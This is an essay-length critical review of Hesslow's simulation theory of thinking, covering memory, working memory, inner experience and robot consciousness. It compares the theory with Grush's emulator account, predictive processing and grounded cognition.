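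A study by Nyberg and colleagues (2000) raises a similar problem. After people had learned to associate written words with sounds, seeing the words activated their auditory cortex. Hesslow rightly cites this as evidence that recall reactivates the senses, but here seeing a word triggered the recall, and nothing in the study suggests that a covert action was needed. People do move their eyes while recalling a scene, but that doesn't establish whether recall usually requires a covert action.

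The theory also does little to explain how remembering differs from imagining. Hesslow suggests that they differ mainly in the behaviour that elicits them. Yet a person can covertly "go to Paris" to remember last year's holiday or to plan next year's, and the covert action seems to be the same, so something else has to mark the remembered trip as having happened. Memory for facts is another gap, because his examples of recall are mostly scenes. He could perhaps treat remembering that Paris is the capital of France as covertly saying so, but the review doesn't develop the idea.

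In his lecture, Hesslow also makes the riskier prediction that damage to sensory cortex should disrupt memories of events. Some patients keep vivid mental images after damage to early visual cortex, which suggests that if he is right, the relevant areas must lie further forward.

### The monkey and the food wells

Working memory is the ability to keep something in mind for seconds while using it. In a common test, a monkey watches an experimenter put food in one of two wells and cover both with identical cards. A screen hides the wells for several seconds, and then the monkey may choose one. In what Hesslow calls the "standard model", special circuits in the prefrontal cortex hold the information during the delay.

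Hesslow suggests that the monkey is performing a long covert action. People can hold a cup or stand still for minutes, so a covert action need not be brief either. When the monkey sees the food disappear, it prepares to lift the card. As long as it keeps preparing, the preparation evokes the sight of the food, so the monkey "knows" where the food is. This would explain why the task needs the prefrontal cortex and also involves sensory cortex, without a separate memory store in either.

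Hesslow refers readers to Postle (2006) for a fuller defence. Postle argued that working memory has no system of its own and emerges when attention recruits systems that evolved for perceiving and acting. In Hesslow's account, covert action rather than attention recruits these systems, which makes his version more specific and easier to prove wrong.

The food-well task is an easy case for Hesslow's theory because the monkey knows during the delay which way it will have to reach. It could solve the task by keeping that reach prepared, without ever calling up the sight of the food. It couldn't prepare a reach if it instead had to remember a picture and then pick it out from two, without knowing which side the picture would be on. Hesslow would then need some other covert action, such as looking at the picture again or, in a person, naming it, and he doesn't say what would count.

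Evidence that sensory cortex is involved in working memory has grown stronger. In 2009 Harrison and Tong used activity in early visual cortex to tell which of two striped patterns people were keeping in mind. But other researchers doubt that the activity has to be continuous. In 2008 Mongillo and colleagues proposed that temporary changes in the connections between cells could preserve a memory while the cells were mostly quiet. Researchers still disagree about how much working memory depends on each mechanism. If people can hold something in mind without continuous activity, a prolonged covert action can't be the whole explanation.

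### Seeing things that aren't there

Someone who imagines an apple seems to see something, yet there is no apple in the head, and it is hard to say what a mental apple could be made of. Hesslow replies that things don't have to exist to be visible. We see people in mirrors and on television, but nobody concludes that the television contains "mental" people. The screen sends the eye a pattern of light like the one real people would send. Similarly, one part of the brain can produce activity in visual cortex like the activity the eyes normally cause, so we can see an apple that isn't there.

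Comparing the inner world to a television suggests a viewer inside the brain, which Hesslow wants to avoid. His lecture makes clearer how he does so. He denies that the brain creates an image. On his account, seeing a tree means that a stimulus prompts many possible responses, such as pointing at the tree, describing it or drawing it. Imagining a tree means that activity produced within the brain prompts the same responses. This account needs neither an inner viewer nor a mental tree, but readers who think seeing is more than being ready to respond will think it leaves something out.

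Hesslow calls an inner world an unavoidable consequence of simulation. If covert actions produce brain activity like that of perception, a person can do something that resembles acting and perceiving without interacting with the outside world, and no further mechanism is needed.

Hesslow presents this as an answer to part of what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness. Chalmers asked why physical processes should give rise to a "rich inner life at all". Part of that question is why people experience sights and sounds that aren't reaching their senses. If simulation works as Hesslow describes, it answers this part fairly well. The experiences would resemble perception because the brain activity does. But Chalmers also wants to know why any of this activity feels like something, including when someone looks at a real apple. The theory explains imagining by its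 likeness to perceiving, so it can't explain why imagining feels like something unless someone can explain why perceiving does. Hesslow acknowledges that Chalmers's question seems to be broader than the one simulation answers.

### Could a simple robot have an inner world?

If an inner world follows from simulation, a machine that simulates should have one too. In *The inner world of a simple robot*, Hesslow and Jirenhed (2007) argue that a robot able to simulate perception can plausibly be said to have an inner world in the same sense as people do. They concede that the robot is extremely simple, but think it could be improved, without any new principle, until the description seemed reasonable. In *Must Machines Be Zombies?* (2007), they go further and attribute subjective experience to the robot, or to an extended version of it.

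In his lecture, Hesslow responds to two objections to the idea that the robot has an inner world. One is that the robot contains only a chain of causes and effects. The other is that if its internal signals make an inner world, any internal event in any machine should do the same. He answers by imagining a better robot, which responds differently to different inputs and can respond to a single input in many ways. For example, it could describe an obstacle or draw it. It could do all this with simulated obstacles too.

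That reply would exclude a thermostat, and it fits his view of seeing as readiness to respond. It is also a proposed solution to what *The Pretty Hard Problem and Robot Consciousness* calls the "Pretty Hard Problem", finding general criteria for which things have experiences. But the robot of 2005 couldn't describe or draw anything. Its self-generated input had more to do with counting steps than with how the corridors looked, so any inner world it had may not have included the corridors.

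Shanahan, who built the robot with the coloured cylinders, thinks simulation may explain the content of conscious thought but not what separates conscious from unconscious activity in the brain. This gap is serious for Hesslow because he holds that anticipation accompanies nearly everything people do, and most of it presumably goes unnoticed. To fill it, Shanahan borrows global workspace theory. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel and compete, and the brain processes information consciously when the winning processes broadcast it to all the others. His robot contains a small version of this arrangement, though he puts "conscious" in quotation marks when he describes it.

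Hesslow appears to reject the question. In his lecture, he asks when the person who saw the red ball became conscious, and answers "It didn't!" The person can report having thought about kicking the ball, but on his account there is no further moment at which the person becomes conscious. He would still have to explain why people can report some of their covert actions and not others, which is close to the question Shanahan wanted answered.

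## How does the theory differ from internal models, predictive processing and grounded cognition?

Hesslow builds his theory from associations alone, without symbols, representations (states of the brain that stand for something) or internal models. He notes that internal models have become a common explanation in theories of movement and consciousness. He also denies that simulation needs a system of its own, whereas some researchers attribute it to a separate simulator, such as the cerebellum.

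Hesslow doesn't discuss predictive processing or grounded cognition by name in the review, so any comparison with them comes from someone else. He cites nothing by Karl Friston or Andy Clark, two leading proponents of predictive processing, or by Lawrence Barsalou, the psychologist who developed one of the main theories of grounded cognition.

### How an emulator works

Hesslow cites the philosopher Rick Grush as one of several modern authors with similar ideas. Grush starts from the problem that signals from a moving hand reach the brain too late to guide the early part of a fast reach. *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* (Grush, 2002) proposes that the brain has an emulator, which mimics how the body responds to commands. The emulator works in three steps.

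1. The brain sends a command to the muscles and a copy of it to the emulator.
2. The emulator predicts the body's new state, and from that the signal the senses should deliver.
3. When the real signal arrives, the brain compares it with the prediction and corrects its estimate.

For a single quantity that the senses measure directly, such as the position of a hand, the prediction is

x′(t) = V·x(t−1) + e(t)

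Here x(t−1) is the last estimate, V describes how the state changes by itself, and e(t) is the effect of the command. The correction is

x(t) = x′(t) + K·(S(t) − x′(t))

where S(t) is the real signal. K, the "Kalman gain", is a number between 0 and 1, and it is higher when the senses are more reliable than the prediction. Suppose a hand is at rest at 10 cm (so V = 1), the command should move it 5 cm, the eyes report 13 cm, and K is 0.25. The prediction is 15 cm, and the new estimate is 15 + 0.25 × (13 − 15) = 14.5 cm.

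To imagine the movement, the brain blocks the command to the muscles and sets K to 0, so the senses no longer correct the emulator's estimate. The hand stays at 10 cm, but the estimate moves to 15 cm, and the person seems to feel the hand there.

Grush uses this account to criticise theories on which imagining a movement is just running the motor system with its output blocked. A plan for a movement specifies muscle tensions or joint angles, but an imagined movement consists of sensations. Grush thinks only the body or an emulator of the body could turn the plan into sensations. For example, some people who have lost an arm feel a phantom arm that they cannot move. They can plan to raise it and know what they are failing to do, but the plan produces no feeling of movement. Similarly, someone who imagines twisting a letter "d" presumably prepares the same hand movement as someone who imagines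 twisting a "b", but the two people picture different things.

This objection is aimed at Jeannerod and Scott Johnson, and it doesn't work against Hesslow. In his theory, anticipation supplies the missing link, and because anticipation depends on context, preparing to twist a "d" calls up a twisted "d". Hesslow could even use Grush's tentative explanation of the paralysed phantoms. Many of these patients had a paralysed arm before the amputation, so for a long time they felt no movement when they tried to move it, and they learned to expect none.

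### Is a set of learned predictions already a model?

Grush writes that, for his purposes, it doesn't matter how an emulator makes its predictions. It could be a large associative memory that looks up what followed similar commands in the past. By that standard, Hesslow's theory contains an emulator, even if he doesn't call it one.

Hesslow accepts that associations could explain how the brain builds an internal model, if the model is only a pattern of connection strengths that happens to give the right outputs. He credits the suggestion to *Robots with internal models* (2003) by Holland and Goodman, two engineers who wanted to build a conscious machine. He still avoids the term "internal model" because he thinks it seems to explain more than it does. He compares it to "dormitive virtues", from Molière's joke about a doctor who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing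 power.

In *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation*, Pezzulo (2011) starts from much the same mechanism as Hesslow but draws the opposite conclusion about representations. Pezzulo argues that the ability to predict the results of one's own actions was the first form of representation, and that animals later came to use it for thinking. If so, Hesslow has described where representations come from rather than done without them.

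The difference between internal models and Hesslow's theory can be largely a matter of wording, as a robot called Murphy, built by Bartlett Mel in the 1980s, shows. Murphy had an arm with three joints and a camera that fed a grid of 64 by 64 units. While Murphy moved its arm, each unit received the camera's signal, a copy of the motor command and input from neighbouring units, and the grid learned what image would follow each command. Murphy could then disconnect the arm and camera, try out movements on the grid until one reached the target without hitting anything, and carry out the solution in one go. Grush treats the grid as an emulator, but Murphy illustrates Hesslow's theory equally well, because the same grid was used for seeing and imagining and worked by learned associations between actions and images.

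The dispute is substantive when a model has parts that correspond to parts of the world, which Grush calls an "articulated" model. One group of nerve cells might stand for the angle of the elbow and another for the arm's resistance to being turned, and the two would affect each other as the real quantities do. If a weight were strapped to someone's wrist, an articulated model could adjust one quantity and get a whole range of movements roughly right, while a memory of past commands and results would have to relearn them more or less one by one. If people adapt by adjusting one quantity, associations between actions and sensations are probably not enough to explain it.

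Chrisley's network, which Hesslow uses to argue that associations can serve the function of a map, raises the same issue. *Connectionist Synthetic Epistemology* (Chrisley and Holland, 1994) describes how the network learns about a simulated world of 81 squares, each of which gives one of at most 16 sensations. Many squares therefore feel identical, and the network can't predict the next sensation from the present one and the next move alone. It solves this with an internal code for its location. One part of the network produces a new code from the current code and a move, and another part predicts the sensation from the new code. The network learned a route by going over it in memory, and where the route crossed itself, the codes it developed for the crossing on different visits often worked in the same way. It could then predict what it would sense on a path it had never taken.

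Hesslow writes as if the network learned to link a sensation and a movement to the next sensation, but that isn't quite what it learned. In these experiments, Chrisley and Holland didn't give it the current sensation as an input, so that it had to rely on its own codes. They argue that people need something similar. If you stepped out of a lecture theatre in Skövde, Sweden, and your colleagues redecorated it to look like one you know in Brighton, you would be puzzled when you came back, but you wouldn't think you were in Brighton.

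Hesslow is right that a network can learn a map without anyone building one in. But his chain contains only sensations and prepared actions, and the location code is neither. He could add the code as a third kind of activity, also learned by association, but he would then have to explain why something that stands for a place isn't a representation.

### Do fewer assumptions make a better theory?

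Hesslow thinks a strong argument for the theory is that it assumes so few kinds of thing. He combines this with an argument from evolution. All mammals have a motor and sensory cortex, a cerebellum, basal ganglia and a hippocampus, and the basic design of these structures is the same in people as in rats and cows. Theories that explain human thought by special circuits, such as an inborn universal grammar, seem to require a large evolutionary leap, whereas Hesslow's theory requires only differences of degree, such as faster or more precise associations, or room for more of them.

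The theory also explains why brain structures usually associated with movement are active when people think. The cerebellum and basal ganglia are active during the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people plan how to rearrange coloured balls in as few moves as possible. Damage to the cerebellum seems to impair thinking in several ways, and patients with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the basal ganglia, do the puzzle worse or differently. Hesslow argues that these structures are involved because a covert movement needs the same timing and coordination as a real one. The cerebellum could also receive the same signals from imagined mistakes as from real ones, which would explain how people can learn from mistakes they only imagine.

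This is a good explanation, but supporters of emulators have one too. Grush cites a study by Hubbard and colleagues of the size-weight illusion, in which the larger of two equally heavy objects feels lighter. Patients with damage to the cerebellum didn't experience the illusion. Hubbard's team suggested that people normally simulate lifting both objects, expect the larger one to be heavier, and are surprised when it isn't. They also suggested that the cerebellum acts as the emulator. Hesslow could reply that the cerebellum was helping to coordinate a covert lift.

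Hesslow's objection to a separate simulator isn't decisive, because Grush's emulator also works during ordinary movement and perception. In *Making Sense of Embodiment*, Svensson and Ziemke (2004) reported that Hesslow himself had suggested in 2002 that the cerebellum might be involved in anticipation. They regarded the neural basis of anticipation as an open question.

The evolutionary argument doesn't favour Hesslow over Grush, since Grush also points out that his mechanism could have evolved from the control of movement, though he adds that such considerations are far from conclusive. The argument doesn't count against mental maps, because rats have place cells that might form such a map. And Hesslow doesn't show that differences of degree are large enough to explain why people plan holidays and cows don't.

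A more serious difficulty is that the theory is simple partly because it is unfinished. Hesslow writes that an action calls up its "most probable consequences", but he gives no rule for how the brain works out what is probable, or how far one surprise should change the association. He also says little about what selects the next covert action, a gap Shanahan had to fill in his robot. Grush has a rule for weighing predictions against the senses, but he also leaves gaps, assuming that some "executive process" decides when to run the emulator and that something else sets its starting state. We can't tell which theory needs fewer parts until someone fills the gaps in both. Hesslow's might still turn out simpler, since rules for learning associations can be very short.

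### Prediction as thinking ahead, or as perception itself

In Grush's theory the brain already uses predictions to interpret sensory input, but predictive processing takes this much further. *Tracing the Roots of Cognition in Predictive Processing* describes a basic scheme in which higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, and the lower levels send back the errors, until the error is as small as possible. The prediction left at the end of this exchange is what the person perceives.

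Hesslow's theory and predictive processing differ in what the brain predicts. Hesslow is mainly concerned with the results of a person's own actions, which the brain calls up before they happen. In predictive processing, the brain also predicts its current input, including input unrelated to the person's actions.

Predictive processing and Hesslow's theory also differ in the role of error. In predictive processing, error corrects the current guess and improves later predictions. In Hesslow's theory, a simulated perception leads to the next covert action whether or not it has been checked. He mentions errors mainly as something people can imagine and learn from.

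Predictive processing treats perception itself as prediction, whereas Hesslow does not. In predictive processing, even seeing a real apple depends on activity that the brain generates itself and that light from the apple corrects. This makes the similarity between seeing and imagining less surprising, but it also implies that Hesslow's account of both is not quite right.

Hesslow's theory and predictive processing differ most in how they explain action. In active inference, the version of predictive processing that covers movement, the brain predicts how the arm will feel once it has moved, instead of issuing a motor command, and the body then moves the arm to match. Hesslow reverses this order. In his theory, the brain first prepares the movement, and that preparation evokes the sensation.

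Experiments could help decide between Hesslow's theory and predictive processing. Grush points out that imagining a vase of flowers doesn't obviously involve any movement. If disrupting people's preparation to move or look made the imagined vase disappear, that would favour Hesslow, because predictive processing gives less reason to expect an image of a motionless object to depend on preparing an action. If people listened to a tune without preparing to act, and activity in their auditory cortex rose in proportion to how unexpected each note was, that would favour predictive processing. Hesslow could explain why hearing a familiar tune evokes the next note, but his theory gives no reason to expect a signal that tracks the size of the prediction error.

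### What a cup is, and what comes after it

Svensson and Ziemke group Hesslow with Grush and Barsalou because all three explain thinking by the reuse of brain systems for perceiving and acting. But Barsalou mainly wants to explain concepts. He proposes that people understand "there is a cup on the table" by recombining fragments of past perceptions, such as the shape of a table and the colour of a cup. In the example of the person in bed who wants a glass of water, Barsalou would explain what makes a thought about a glass *about* glasses, whereas Hesslow explains why the thought of the bedroom door leads to the thought of the landing.

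*Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (Friedrich, Fischer and Raab, 2025) lists Hesslow's theory among many that share the mechanism of simulation. One can accept that mechanism without accepting the rest of Barsalou's theory, to which Hesslow would presumably object because Barsalou treats the reactivated fragments as symbols.

Pezzulo shows how the two projects might be combined. Someone who has often lifted a particular cup knows its weight in the sense that they grip it correctly. By simulating the lift, they can turn this knowledge into a fact they can state and use for other purposes, such as deciding whether the cup would make a good paperweight. Hesslow could use this idea to fill the gap in his account of memory for facts, although Pezzulo presents it as a theory of representation.

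Critics of grounded cognition reply that the brain may reactivate perceptions *because* a person has understood something. After reading "The ranger saw the eagle in the sky", people are quicker to name a picture of an eagle with its wings spread. Caramazza, Anzellotti and colleagues (2014), in *Embodied Cognition and Mirror Neurons*, point out that readers might understand the sentence first and picture the bird afterwards. They also cite patients who can tell colours apart but no longer know what colour things are, and others with the reverse problem. These cases rule out the idea that knowing about colour is only reactivating the mechanisms for seeing it.

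Their best evidence concerns the motor cortex, which normally responds differently to action verbs than to other verbs. This difference disappeared when researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt an area of the temporal lobe involved in the meaning of action verbs. The motor activity therefore seems to depend on processing elsewhere. Studies that stimulated the motor cortex itself gave inconsistent results.

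This criticism applies less to Hesslow than to Barsalou, because Hesslow's theory isn't about how words get their meanings. He could accept that hearing "kick" first activates its meaning elsewhere in the brain and only then prepares a kick. But his theory does require the covert action to affect what comes next. If people could follow a train of thought just as well while something disrupted the relevant motor and sensory activity, that activity would be a by-product of thinking, and his theory would be wrong.

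Abstract concepts such as justice are a problem for both theories because people can't see or touch them. Friedrich and colleagues report several replies. People might ground abstract concepts in emotions, sensations from inside the body, social experience, or awareness of their own thinking, such as the experience of recognising that something is true. They might also understand abstract concepts through metaphors based on concrete experience, as when they think of time as movement through space.

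One well-known experiment seemed to support the link between abstract meaning and action. People responded faster when their hand moved in the same direction as a transfer described in a sentence, even when the transfer was abstract, as in "she told you the story". A careful replication by a team that included the original researchers failed to find the effect. The team concluded that the experiment was a poor test of the idea but did not conclude that the idea was wrong, and others have attributed the failure to small differences in design. Friedrich and colleagues complain that supporters of several incompatible theories had all claimed the original result as evidence, which suggests that it was never a strong test of any of them.

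The terms are also still disputed. In *What we mean when we say semantic*, Reilly, Shain and colleagues (2024) had 52 specialists define 17 of them, including "simulation" and "representation". The group revised and voted on the definitions until each had more than 80% support.

Hesslow's example, "going to Paris", is an abstract *action*, so it doesn't help much to explain a concept like justice. His most promising reply is probably that we think about justice in inner speech, with one silent word prompting the next. That would explain how the train of thought continues, but not what the words mean, because each would lead only to more words. According to Friedrich and colleagues, the most widely accepted view is now a hybrid, in which people use reactivated experience for some purposes and a format not tied to any sense for others. This is compatible with Hesslow's claim that "some very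 important kinds of thinking" are simulation. But if the hybrid view is right, some thinking involves the kind of representation he hoped to avoid.
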